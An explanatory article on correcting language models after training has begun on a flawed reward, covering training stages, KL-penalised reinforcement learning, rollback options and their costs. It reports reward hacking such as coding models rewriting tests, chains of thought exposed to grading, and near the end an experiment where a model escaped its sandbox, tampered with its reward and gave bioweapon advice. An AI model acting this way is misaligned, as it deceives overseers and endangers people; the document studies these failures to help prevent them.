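# Correcting an AI model after training has begun on a flawed reward

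## How models are trained and where a reward can go wrong

OpenAI had already begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, when it found out why its language models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward, a score used in training, that was unintentionally higher for answers that mentioned creatures.

A goblin in an answer does little harm. But developers also use rewards to teach models to write code, reason and refuse dangerous requests, and any of those rewards can favour behaviour the developer did not intend. A reward that does this is a *flawed reward*. A developer may notice the behaviour long before finding the reward behind it, and by then the model may be partly trained, finished or in use. What the developer can still do depends on what the reward has already changed in the model, which depends on how training works.

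### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. Training adjusts the weights, and using the model afterward does not change them.

The first stage is *pretraining*, in which software adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting *base model* holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues the text with the same question about Germany and Italy.

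Everything after that is called *post-training*. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers. It still predicts the next token, but now on example conversations in which an assistant replies well. People wrote most of the early examples, while later recipes largely use examples written by other models. Tülu 3, a recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in full, used about a million examples, largely from systems such as GPT-4o. If a flawed reward gave one model a bad habit, a second model can pick up that habit by training on the first model's text, even if the second model was never trained on that reward.

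In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples. A grader scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed RL runs, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL against a checking program teaches judgement.

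In practice, developers repeat these stages and use the output of one in the next. Lambert describes four steps that the Chinese developer DeepSeek took after pretraining to build its reasoning model R1. It began with SFT on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning from R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL. It then ran RL on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off, used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 new examples for another round of SFT, and finished with more RL. Each step is a *training run*, one continuous process of updating the weights, and a released model is usually the product of several. RL for R1 took far less computing than pretraining the base model (147,000 GPU-hours compared with 2.8 million), though RL has since taken a growing share of developers' computing.

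During a training run, developers save copies of the model's weights, called *checkpoints*, from which training can resume. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prefers the word "snapshots". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports some behaviours of earlier snapshots alongside tests of the final one. If developers discover that a reward is flawed, a checkpoint saved before they started using it is valuable because the reward never affected that copy.

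### From a score to a change in the weights

RL trains a model on *rollouts*. A rollout is one answer the model generates to a training prompt or, if the task is to operate a computer, the whole sequence of actions it takes. Commonly, the model produces several rollouts for the same prompt, the grader scores each, and the software compares each score with the group's average. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens in above-average rollouts more probable and those in below-average rollouts less probable. The updated model produces the next batch of rollouts, and the process repeats.

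Suppose two rollouts explain the same software bug equally well, but one compares the bug to a goblin. A grader that rewards playfulness gives the goblin answer 0.8 and the plain one 0.6. The goblin answer scores above the average of 0.7, so the update makes it more likely. As Lambert explains, the score usually applies to the complete response, so the explanation, the punctuation and the goblin all get the same credit. Over many prompts, the model learns to write about goblins if they appear more often in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones, while the effect cancels out if they appear equally often in both.

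Developers often add a brake. Slightly simplified, the quantity that training then maximises is

average score − β × KL(current model, starting model)

where the average runs over many prompts and rollouts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the current model assigns to answers have drifted from those of the model as it stood when the stage began, and β sets the price of drift. A large β keeps the model near its starting point and so limits what a flawed reward can do to it. The penalty applies to wanted and unwanted change alike, though. And if an earlier stage has already taught the habit, the starting model has it too, so the penalty works to preserve it.

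### What does the grading

For tasks with checkable results, the grader can be a program that runs unit tests (small automatic checks that code behaves correctly) or compares a final number with an answer key.

When quality is a matter of opinion, developers often train a *reward model*. They collect pairs of answers, have people pick the better one in each pair, and adapt a language model to give each answer a single score, with preferred answers scoring higher. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. An answer that scores one point higher is therefore preferred about 73% of the time. Because the reward model learns from people's picks without a definition of quality, it learns whatever features went with winning, which can include tone and formatting.

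A developer can also ask an ordinary language model to score the answer. This is cheaper than collecting human judgements, but the reward then reflects that model's biases and blind spots.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these graders as stand-ins for an ideal score that would reflect exactly what the developer wants but that nobody can compute. A reward is *misspecified* whenever it fails to rank answers as the ideal score would. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing what the developer meant the score to measure. It is a stronger condition than misspecification because it requires training to move the model towards answers that raise the actual score and lower the ideal one. A misspecified reward can work well early in training, when the high scores mostly go to good answers. Problems arise when further optimisation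 pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the data behind the grader. In one run that Verma mentions, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

By these definitions, the goblin reward was misspecified. It is less clear that it led to reward hacking, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be otherwise just as good.

### Three defects

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits, from surface features such as length up to the software environment where a task runs. A developer who has to repair the training will find it more useful to ask which part of the scoring was wrong.

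Sometimes the criterion is bad because it favours a feature that nobody wanted. For example, OpenAI's reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". More familiar cases are rewards that favour long-winded answers or *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A grader with a bad criterion can work exactly as its builders designed it, so there may be no malfunction to find.

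When the grader is faulty, the aim is right but the model can pass the test without doing the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests so that its broken code passes. Automated graders can have this flaw too, even though programs are often considered objective. A program that checks only the final number in a mathematics problem gives full marks to both a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

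The remaining defect is wrong input, where the grader receives information it should not have. Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. Developers who want to check it for signs of misbehaviour have reason to keep it out of the scoring, since a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws on Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). It reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, and that the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the April system card, Anthropic writes only that an incident could have influenced how the model uses its reasoning. *Anthropic Risk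 Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's later report of August 2026, lists a section on chains of thought exposed to grading.

A reward with the wrong input may rank final answers well and still train something the developer did not mean to train. This defect is hard to spot from the answers, so Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in a rollout and checking whether the score changes by more than its usual random variation.

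The three defects need different repairs, and they also differ in how easily a developer can tell which rollouts they affected. Wrong input should be the easiest to trace if the developer recorded what each grader received. With a faulty grader, someone has to review the rollouts to find the ones where the model cheated. A bad criterion affects every score the grader gave under it, and in most of them the effect may be too small to notice.

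### Correcting the cause and patching the result

A *root-cause correction* removes the source of a behaviour, whether a reward or a set of examples, and retrains any model which that source shaped. Deleting a flawed reward without retraining protects future models but leaves the weights of models already trained on it unchanged.

A *runtime patch* is applied when a model is used and doesn't change its weights. It may be a filter on the output or an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message. Lambert lists patching behaviours among the ordinary uses of system prompts. OpenAI responded to the goblins by removing the reward and filtering training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5's training had started too early for those changes, so OpenAI patched it with an instruction in Codex, its coding tool.

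A patch is quick to apply and easy to withdraw, but it works only in products that include it. If another product uses the same weights without the instruction, the behaviour can return. An option between a patch and a root-cause correction is to train the finished model further to avoid the behaviour. This changes the weights, but it may not remove what the model learned earlier, so that has to be tested by experiment.

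### What "training has begun" can mean

OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 "started training before we found the root cause" and does not specify which stage had started. The difference is large.

If only pretraining is under way, no reward has yet affected the new model, so the developer can correct the reward and clean the SFT examples before using them, without repeating any training. However, the training data can include text from other models, as Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos Preview, so it may already contain an older model's habits.

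If SFT has started, the examples the model has already trained on have changed its weights, but the developer can still filter the remaining examples and fix the reward before RL begins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, so the model could have picked up the habit of using these words even without a flawed reward in its own RL.

Correcting a reward during RL affects only the updates that follow. To undo the earlier updates, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the flaw and repeat the training done since then. Once the model is finished, the developer can still do this if the checkpoint exists, or can instead train the model further or apply a runtime patch.

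These stages are harder to separate when the output of one becomes training data for another. In a sequence like R1's, where one round of RL supplies examples for the next round of SFT, a flaw from the first round could remain in the 800,000 examples even after the developer had fixed the reward and gone back to the base model. Other developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own RL, and then train a single final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine such specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. A flawed reward used to train one specialist could affect the final model even if it never scored the final model's outputs. The developer might need to retrain only that specialist to correct the flaw, but would then have to repeat the final stage as well.

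## Why correcting the reward does not correct the model

In the earlier example of two explanations of a software bug, the playful grader gave 0.8 to the one that mentioned a goblin and 0.6 to the one that didn't. Once the developer fixes the grader, both score 0.6, which is also their average, so the update does not change their probabilities. If the model had come to mention goblins in one answer out of eight, it will continue to do so at about that rate.

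Removing the incentive for a habit therefore does not reverse the habit. The corrected reward no longer favours goblins, but it doesn't penalise them either, so the habit won't shrink unless something in training makes goblins less likely. Scoring goblin answers lower would do that, as would training on examples without goblins. The penalty for drift can also do it, but only if the developer measures drift from a model that did not have the habit.

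### Where penalised training ends up

With the drift penalty, RL maximises the average score minus β × KL. For any β above zero (and scores that have an upper limit), exactly one set of answer probabilities achieves the maximum:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible answer to a given prompt, and r(y) is its score. The *reference model* is the fixed model from which drift is measured, and p_ref(y) is the probability that it gives answer y. β sets how strongly training penalizes drift, exp is the exponential function, and p*(y) is the probability of answer y once training has gone as far as it can. ∝ means "proportional to". Each product is divided by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

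Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. It needs only the fact that KL is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. For any candidate set of probabilities p, rearranging the terms gives

average score − β × KL(p, p_ref) = constant − β × KL(p, p*)

The constant doesn't depend on p, so the left side is largest when the KL on the right is zero, which happens only when p equals p*. Dymetman traces this result to work on control theory from 2007 and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

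To see what happens to a habit, compare two answers, A with the habit and B without it. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B makes the common total cancel:

p*(A)/p*(B) = p_ref(A)/p_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of one response over another by a factor that depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the factor is 1 and the odds stay as they were in the reference model. So when the corrected reward gives responses the same score with or without a habit, the choice of reference model determines how much of the habit remains.

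### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the reference model shows the habit in 2% of answers, so the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. A flawed reward gives answers with the habit a bonus of 0.1 and otherwise scores all answers alike. With β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the odds rise by a factor of e², about 7.39, to 0.151. The habit now appears in 13.1% of answers.

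Suppose the developer then starts another run from this flawed model, keeps the bonus, and uses the model as the new reference. The odds rise by a factor of 7.39 again, to about 1.11, and the habit reaches 52.7%. The reference is usually the fine-tuned model from which the run starts, as *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) explains. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that k rounds of this kind have the same optimum as a single run with β divided by k. A habit can therefore grow from one run to the next even if the bonus stays the same.

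Now let the developer find the flaw when the habit stands at 13.1%. What happens next depends on both the new reward and the reference:

| Reward for the habit | Reference model | Habit after training to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1 | Original (2%) | 13.1% |
| Bonus of 0.1 | Flawed (13.1%) | 52.7% |
| None | Original (2%) | 2% |
| None | Flawed (13.1%) | 13.1% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | Flawed (13.1%) | 2% |

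When drift is measured from the original reference model, the drift penalty brings the habit back down after the bonus is removed. At a rate of 13.1%, the penalty is 0.1 larger for an answer with the habit than for one without it, a difference the bonus had exactly offset. Without the bonus, this difference pushes the rate down and shrinks to zero as the rate returns to 2%.

When the flawed model is the reference, it is not penalized for drift because it already matches that reference. The developer therefore has to penalize the habit in the reward. Returning the habit to 2% takes a penalty of 0.1, the same size as the original bonus. After two flawed runs, with the habit at 52.7% and that model as the reference, it would take a penalty of 0.2. No finite penalty brings the habit to zero, but a penalty of about 0.25 reduces it from 13.1% to 0.1%.

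The oldest available reference isn't always the best one to keep, because it also pulls the model away from skills that it learned in intermediate stages and that the current reward doesn't test. The further the model has moved from the old reference, the more it loses by returning to it.

Ackermann and colleagues note that recent recipes, including those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, drop the anchor, the KL penalty, for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows learning. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference model can produce. In the example, without the penalty, the habit would rise toward 100% for as long as the bonus lasted, and it would stay at whatever level it had reached when the developer removed the bonus.

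### What the example leaves out

Training runs usually stop well short of the optimum. Restoring the original reference model may therefore only partly remove the habit, especially since the pull toward that reference weakens as the habit becomes rarer.

A larger simplification is that the answers differ only in the habit. In practice, answers that exploit a flawed reward may also be worse by the criteria that remain after the correction, and then the corrected reward does push against them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, retrained models that had already learned to exploit a flawed reward. They first estimated what each model had learned to maximise by comparing its answers with those it gave before RL. They then split that estimate into features, marked those that were unusually strong in known examples of hacking, and trained the model further. They measured drift from the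 flawed model itself. Going by the worked example, that arrangement should bring no improvement without a penalty.

Beigi and colleagues tracked the gap between the flawed reward's score and a trusted score that stood in for true quality. Dropping the marked features cut the gap from 1.86 to 0.62, and subtracting them as a penalty cut it to 0.41. In a separate test on an overcautious model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 10.8% when the features were dropped and to 8.2% with the penalty.

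The penalty did better both times, but removing the incentive accounted for most of the gain, probably because the remaining features still distinguished good answers from bad ones and the hacked answers scored poorly on them. A harmless verbal habit may not lower an answer's score in this way. If an answer that mentions a goblin is as clear and correct as one that doesn't, a reward for clarity and correctness will not make the model mention goblins less often.

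The example also assumes that the developer knows how to write a corrected reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an attempt to repair a reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs of answers, aimed at known exploits, to its original training set of roughly 30,000 pairs. Training against the repaired reward model still led to reward hacking, mostly through new exploits. In the experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), explicitly penalising the hacks that a detector caught led to hacks that it missed.

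Verma argues that some flaws lie in the form of a reward. If the grader adds separate bonuses for desirable behaviours, changing their sizes only replaces one exploit with another, so Verma proposes giving the bonuses only when the answer is correct. That would stop a model from collecting bonuses for wrong answers, but it would not have caught the goblins, because a correct answer can contain them.

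### How a habit spreads to other prompts

The formula treats each prompt separately, so a bonus given under one prompt changes only the answers to that prompt. A real model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt also alters weights that the model uses for others.

OpenAI applied its flawed reward only under the Nerdy personality's prompt, yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Training could confine the habit if it included rollouts under other prompts and scored goblins lower there. Otherwise, a model that mentions goblins only when asked to be playful earns the same reward as one that mentions them under any prompt.

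The same proportional rise is smaller in absolute terms when the habit was rarer to begin with. If the factor of 7.39 from the worked example carried over in full to ordinary prompts, where the habit had appeared in 0.1% of answers, it would now appear in about 0.7%. Someone reading a few dozen answers would probably not see it, but it would appear often across millions of users.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly on other subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad medical advice. The model then answered a standard set of 56 questions about other subjects, and another model judged 28.5% of its coherent answers to be misaligned.

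Epifano cites a possible explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone only with an added KL penalty. The broad version is more stable and achieves the same result with a smaller change to the model. These experiments trained models to imitate harmful advice, so they don't show how far RL will spread a verbal habit, but they make it unsafe to assume that a habit will stay where the developer rewarded it.

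The model therefore keeps the habit even after the developer removes the prompt under which the reward applied. Penalizing the habit only under that prompt may not be enough either, because the correction might not spread to other prompts as widely as the habit did.

Shared weights can also help with repair. Epifano trained the misaligned models for 107 more steps. Training on corrected answers to the original medical prompts reduced the misaligned share from 28.5% to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to different medical prompts reduced it to 2.5%. A developer might therefore be able to repair a model without finding every prompt that taught it the behaviour.

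Training on ordinary chat examples in the same experiment brought the share down to 14.9%, even though the examples had nothing to do with medicine. They came from outside the model and did not share its misalignment, so imitating them could improve its behaviour in general. In RL, the model learns from its own rollouts, and if the grader's scores do not depend on a habit, they do not push the model away from it. The drop is therefore compatible with the claim that removing an incentive does not itself push the model back. Epifano leaves open whether the extra training removed the misalignment or only suppressed it.

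### How a habit passes to later models

SFT on an earlier model's rollouts can pass on a habit because it raises the probability of every token in an example, including those that mention a goblin in an otherwise useful explanation. If 13.1% of the examples show the habit, a model that imitates them perfectly will show it in 13.1% of its answers. The habit can also be more common in the examples than in the rollouts, because developers tend to keep high-scoring rollouts and the flawed reward raised the scores of rollouts with the habit.

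Fixing the reward doesn't change the stored examples, so a new model trained on them with SFT inherits the old habit. That model then commonly becomes the reference for its own RL, with the habit still present.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how much the starting model can matter. It used a task with a loophole in its grading. The most susceptible model tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to exploit the loophole after SFT on data that included examples of hacking. When the experimenters removed those examples before SFT and then ran the same RL, hacking stayed near zero throughout.

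This may be because the bonus in the formula multiplies the reference model's odds, and even a large factor raises near-zero odds only slightly. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward can make the trained model produce it. A model that starts with a bad habit can therefore keep it under a correct reward, just as a clean starting model can withstand a flawed reward for some time.

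OpenAI also mentions preference data as a way the habit can persist. If the preferred answers happen to contain the habit, a reward model trained on them can learn to favour it. The developer would then have replaced the original flawed reward with another, learned from answers the first one influenced.

Examples of a habit are easy to filter out when they share a telltale word, such as "goblin", but some habits have no such word, and there is evidence that traits can survive filtering. Deleting bad examples also has a limit similar to that of deleting a bonus. In another of Epifano's experiments, deleting a quarter of the bad medical examples before training lowered the misaligned share only from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to separate from chance. Replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5%. With half of the examples, deletion lowered the share to 26.3% and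 replacement to 14.1%.

The comparison with a removed bonus is inexact because the remaining bad examples still trained the model to give bad advice. Still, replacing a bad example does more than deleting it, because it trains the model to give a better answer as well as removing the wrong one.

### Why the early update cannot be subtracted

A developer with saved checkpoints can calculate exactly how much a flawed stage changed each weight, and might subtract that change from the finished model in the hope of keeping everything that later training added.

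If w is the weights before the flawed stage, a is the change during that stage, and b is the change during later training, then the finished model has weights w + a + b, and subtracting a gives w + b. But the later training that produced b started from w + a. That model generated the rollouts that the later graders scored, and the update that makes a good rollout more likely depends on the model's current weights. Later training that started from w would have produced a different change. No training run has produced a model with weights w + b, and there is no guarantee that it would work.

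Subtracting *a* would probably also remove useful things the model learned, because the flawed stage's scores rewarded good answers too. The habit may also be in *b* if later training used examples that the flawed model wrote.

In the worked example, a bonus of 0.1 and a later penalty of 0.1 cancel exactly, because the formula describes only the final probabilities and leaves out the weights and the path training took to reach them. Ackermann and colleagues found that the path matters. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, once with a fixed reference and a weak penalty, and once with a stronger penalty and a reference replaced by the current model every 200 steps. They chose the penalties so that, according to the formula, both runs should reach the same optimum after several replacements.

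At that point the reward model gave the two trained models similar scores, while a separate, larger reward model that stood in for true quality rated the one with the changing reference significantly higher. Replacing the reference helped here, so it is not a mistake in itself. But two methods that should have produced the same model produced different ones, and the score used in training barely showed the difference. Likewise, a developer who cancels an old bonus with a new penalty could bring the habit back to 2% and still have a different model from the one a clean run would have produced.

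## The options once a run has begun

A developer who wants a model that the flaw never influenced has to repeat the affected training without the flaw. That can be slow and expensive, so developers also consider options that keep some or all of the weights the flaw influenced. There are eight options in all, and a developer can combine them.

The developer can *restart* the affected stage from the weights it began with, or return to a *clean checkpoint*, one saved during the stage but before the flaw entered. If the run is still going, the developer can instead correct the reward or the data and let the run continue. If the model is finished, the developer can train it further to correct the unwanted behaviour, or apply a runtime patch. The developer can also withdraw a released model or shelve an unreleased one. Otherwise, it can release the model and disclose the defect, or leave the correction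 to the next model.

| Option | Requires | Costs | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the stage | A known cause, and the weights from before the stage | All the stage's steps so far, and any later stages | Flaws from earlier stages |
| Return to a clean checkpoint | A known cause, the step at which it entered, and a checkpoint from before it | Every step since that checkpoint | Flaws that entered before the checkpoint |
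| Change the reward or data mid-run | A corrected grader or dataset | Little computing, unless the run needs extra steps | What the model has already learned, unless the new training pushes against it |
| Retrain the finished model | Examples or a reward that discourage the behaviour | Another run and a new round of tests | Possibly the behaviour itself, suppressed but not removed |
| Add a runtime patch | An instruction or filter that catches the behaviour | Little computing, and some harmless answers blocked or altered | The weights, and the behaviour wherever the patch is missing |
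| Withdraw or shelve the model | An older model to offer instead, or a willingness to offer none | Lost use and revenue | The flawed reward or data, which can affect the next model |
| Release with the defect disclosed | A good estimate of how serious the defect is | Users' trust, and work for users who must guard against it | The whole defect |
| Leave it to the next model | A correction that is ready before the next model needs it | Waiting | The current model's defect, and any copy of it in the next model's data |

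OpenAI combined two of these options when it patched GPT-5.5 in Codex and left the root-cause correction to later models. In another combination, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company rolled back three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview and then changed the training tasks. Changing the tasks matters because a model that resumes from a clean checkpoint under the same reward is likely to learn the same behaviour again. *AutoRL* (2026) describes changes made without a rollback. Its system of AI agents, which supervises RL runs, made six changes to one run in progress, and four of them corrected errors in the grader.

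Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a method that falls between a restart and a return to a checkpoint. The company collects rollouts from an RL run, uses SFT to train a pre-RL model on about a million of them, and then continues RL from the result. Microsoft AI calls this self-distillation and has used it to recover from runs that collapsed and to transfer progress to newer base models. It adds that filters can reject rollouts that show reward hacking.

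A developer with a flawed reward could use the same method to keep much of what the model learned in the discarded steps without keeping the resulting weights. But the model would relearn any habit that the filter failed to remove from the examples. Microsoft AI also found that rollouts from late in a run are important, and that including some from very early checkpoints noticeably lowered performance. If the flaw entered early, it affected the late rollouts that the developer most wants to reuse.

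### How many steps a correction discards

Suppose that an RL stage has 1,000 steps. A flawed reward enters at step 200, and the developer discovers it at step 700.

| Response at step 700 | RL steps discarded | RL steps still to run | RL steps run in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward and continue | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Return to step 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Restart the RL stage | 700 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
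| Redo the preceding SFT stage, then RL | 700, plus the SFT stage | 1,000, plus the SFT stage | 1,700, plus a second SFT stage |

The last row applies if the flaw was in the SFT data. Every RL checkpoint then descends from a model that had already learned from the flawed examples, so none is clean, even if the RL reward was correct throughout.

Each step of delay in finding the flaw means discarding one more step. If the developer had found it at step 300, returning to step 200 would have discarded only 100 steps. If the developer finds it after the stage has finished, returning to step 200 discards 800 steps and any stage that followed.

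These figures assume a checkpoint at exactly step 200. If the developer saves one every 150 steps, the last clean copy is from step 150, and returning to it discards 550 steps. Frequent checkpoints reduce this loss but take up storage, and the developer has to keep them until it no longer expects to need them.

The developer also has to know when the flaw entered, and the first visible symptom can appear well after that. Suppose the flaw entered at step 200, but someone first notices the habit at step 450, so the developer returns from step 700 to step 400. The restored model has already had 200 steps under the flawed reward. If the developer discovers this only after the second attempt reaches step 700, it has to go back again, to step 200. The two returns discard 800 steps in total, while a single return to step 200 would have discarded 500.

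Microsoft AI had a similar problem with runs that collapsed because of small numerical discrepancies. It reports that resuming from a checkpoint before the collapse was "often not viable" because some instabilities had entered the weights many steps earlier. A flawed reward is a different fault, but a habit that grows gradually can also be well established before anyone notices it. A log of every change to the graders and data would be a more reliable guide to when the flaw began than the model's answers.

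Steps may also differ in how much compute they use. Reasoning models tend to write longer answers as RL proceeds, and Microsoft AI raised its limit on answer length in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000. If each step after step 200 uses twice as much compute as each earlier one, returning from step 700 to step 200 discards 71% of the steps but 83% of the compute used so far in the training stage.

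### What recent runs have cost

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute's report on a family of models whose data and checkpoints it published, gives some of the most detailed public figures on training time and cost. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and related stages took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine, including roughly two for SFT and five for the final RL runs.

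A second pass through post-training might take less computing than the first. The nine days included a search for good settings, in which the team ran SFT at four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel for 36 hours, using 256 GPUs for each. A developer who repeated only the best of the four runs would need a quarter of the computing for SFT. That run would still take 36 hours, and a correction that substantially changed the data or reward might require a new search.

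After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1. The extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same price. This was roughly 8% of the cost of the first 56 days, but the extension took more than a third as long. Lambert describes it as substantial more in the time it took than in total computing, and the same would be true of repeating it.

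Correcting a flaw in the SFT data can take slightly more compute than correcting one in the RL reward, or far more, depending on the model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which adapts two existing models to Cantonese, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for the main RL stage and 327 for continued pretraining, SFT and preference tuning together, so redoing SFT before RL would have added little. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for SFT and 763 for an RL run of 40 steps, so a flaw in the SFT data would have taken far more compute to correct than one in the reward.

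The Cantonese figures also allow a rough estimate of the time and money involved in the 1,000-step example. A typical RL step for the larger model took 889 seconds on what works out to 16 GPUs. At that pace, repeating 500 steps would take about five days and 2,000 GPU-hours, and repeating 700 about seven days and 2,800 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, even the longer repeat would cost less than $6,000, so for a model of this size the lost week would probably matter more than the money.

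Those numbers do not carry over to the largest commercial models, whose developers disclose much less. OpenAI gives neither the length nor the cost of GPT-5.5's training in its account of the goblins. Anthropic says it rolled back three days but does not say how long the whole run was or what those days cost. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether restarting GPT-5.5's training would have been prohibitively expensive, or what share of its RL training Anthropic discarded.

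### Costs beyond computing

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. A developer that returns to a checkpoint or trains the model further therefore has to repeat the tests of its abilities and safety, including any run by outside organisations. Ettinger and colleagues report that evaluating checkpoints takes a larger share of computing during post-training than in earlier training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. In their supervised fine-tuning stage, evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints took about 12 hours after 36 hours of training.

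The discarded steps also contained useful learning unrelated to the flaw. A repeated run will probably recover most of it, but the model generates new rollouts and may not find the same solutions. Engineers also have to reapply any good changes they made during those 500 steps without restoring the flaw.

A delay to one model can delay others if they need the same staff and hardware. Diagnosis takes time too. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its RL *environments* for roughly a month. An environment is a task with the software and grading around it. Anthropic rebuilt the system that runs the environments and required every repaired one to pass a new review before further use. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Anthropic does not say that the freeze delayed a release.

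Developers sometimes stop training altogether when they consider a problem serious enough. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access in September 2026, and resumed on 1 October, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Because the pause was a security measure, it is weak evidence of how long repairing a reward would take.

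A new run can also go wrong in new ways. The final RL runs for the first Olmo 3 reasoning model lost at least a day to instability. Failed RL attempts for *CantoneseLLM v2* used another 775 GPU-hours, nearly half as many as the successful runs used. The figures for the Indic model leave out discarded runs and retries, so they understate what a developer should budget for a second attempt.

A correction can introduce new faults, and review does not catch all of them. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. A developer deciding whether to restart must therefore weigh the known main defect of the current model against unknown defects in its replacement.

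### When a defect can wait

If a behaviour does little harm, the developer may reasonably release the model with a patch and correct the cause in its successor. OpenAI says a single mention of a goblin in an answer could be harmless, "even charming". Retraining GPT-5.5 to remove the goblins would also have delayed all the model's unrelated improvements.

Suppose repeating the training takes three weeks and the next model is due in 13 weeks. Users would wait three weeks longer for a corrected model and then have it for ten weeks. That is probably a bad trade if the flaw is a verbal habit that an instruction mostly suppresses. It looks worse still if the repeat uses hardware reserved for the next model and delays that model too.

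The developer may also have to patch the model at first, because it can't choose a clean checkpoint until it knows what went wrong and when. If it restarts without knowing the cause, it could pay for another full run and get the same behaviour. A patch gives it time to investigate, if the behaviour is mild enough to tolerate in the meantime.

Deferral works only if the correction reaches the next model, so the developer has to fix the reward and also filter or replace any training examples that the current model wrote.

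Releasing a model with some more serious defects may also be reasonable, so long as the developer discloses them. Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during Mythos Preview's development. It released the model anyway, judging that the errors did not pose significant safety risks and that the model appeared to be its best aligned to date. Two earlier Claude models also had the chain-of-thought error, so holding back Mythos Preview would not by itself have taken the defect out of use.

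### When it should not wait

Some defects affect far more than the behaviour that first revealed them. To see what a model would learn without the company's quality controls, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real RL environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

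Anthropic chose those environments because they were flawed, so the experiment does not show how much harm a small number of them would do in an otherwise sound run. But it suggests that delaying a correction because a model cheats only on coding tests is risky.

Retraining the finished model also has risks. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Forecasting* that repeated safety training after each discovered failure can fit a model to the tests that found the failures, and may teach it to hide the misbehaviour. The alternative is to trace failures to the training data and filter it, which they describe as slow and expensive. They propose predicting such failures before training starts.

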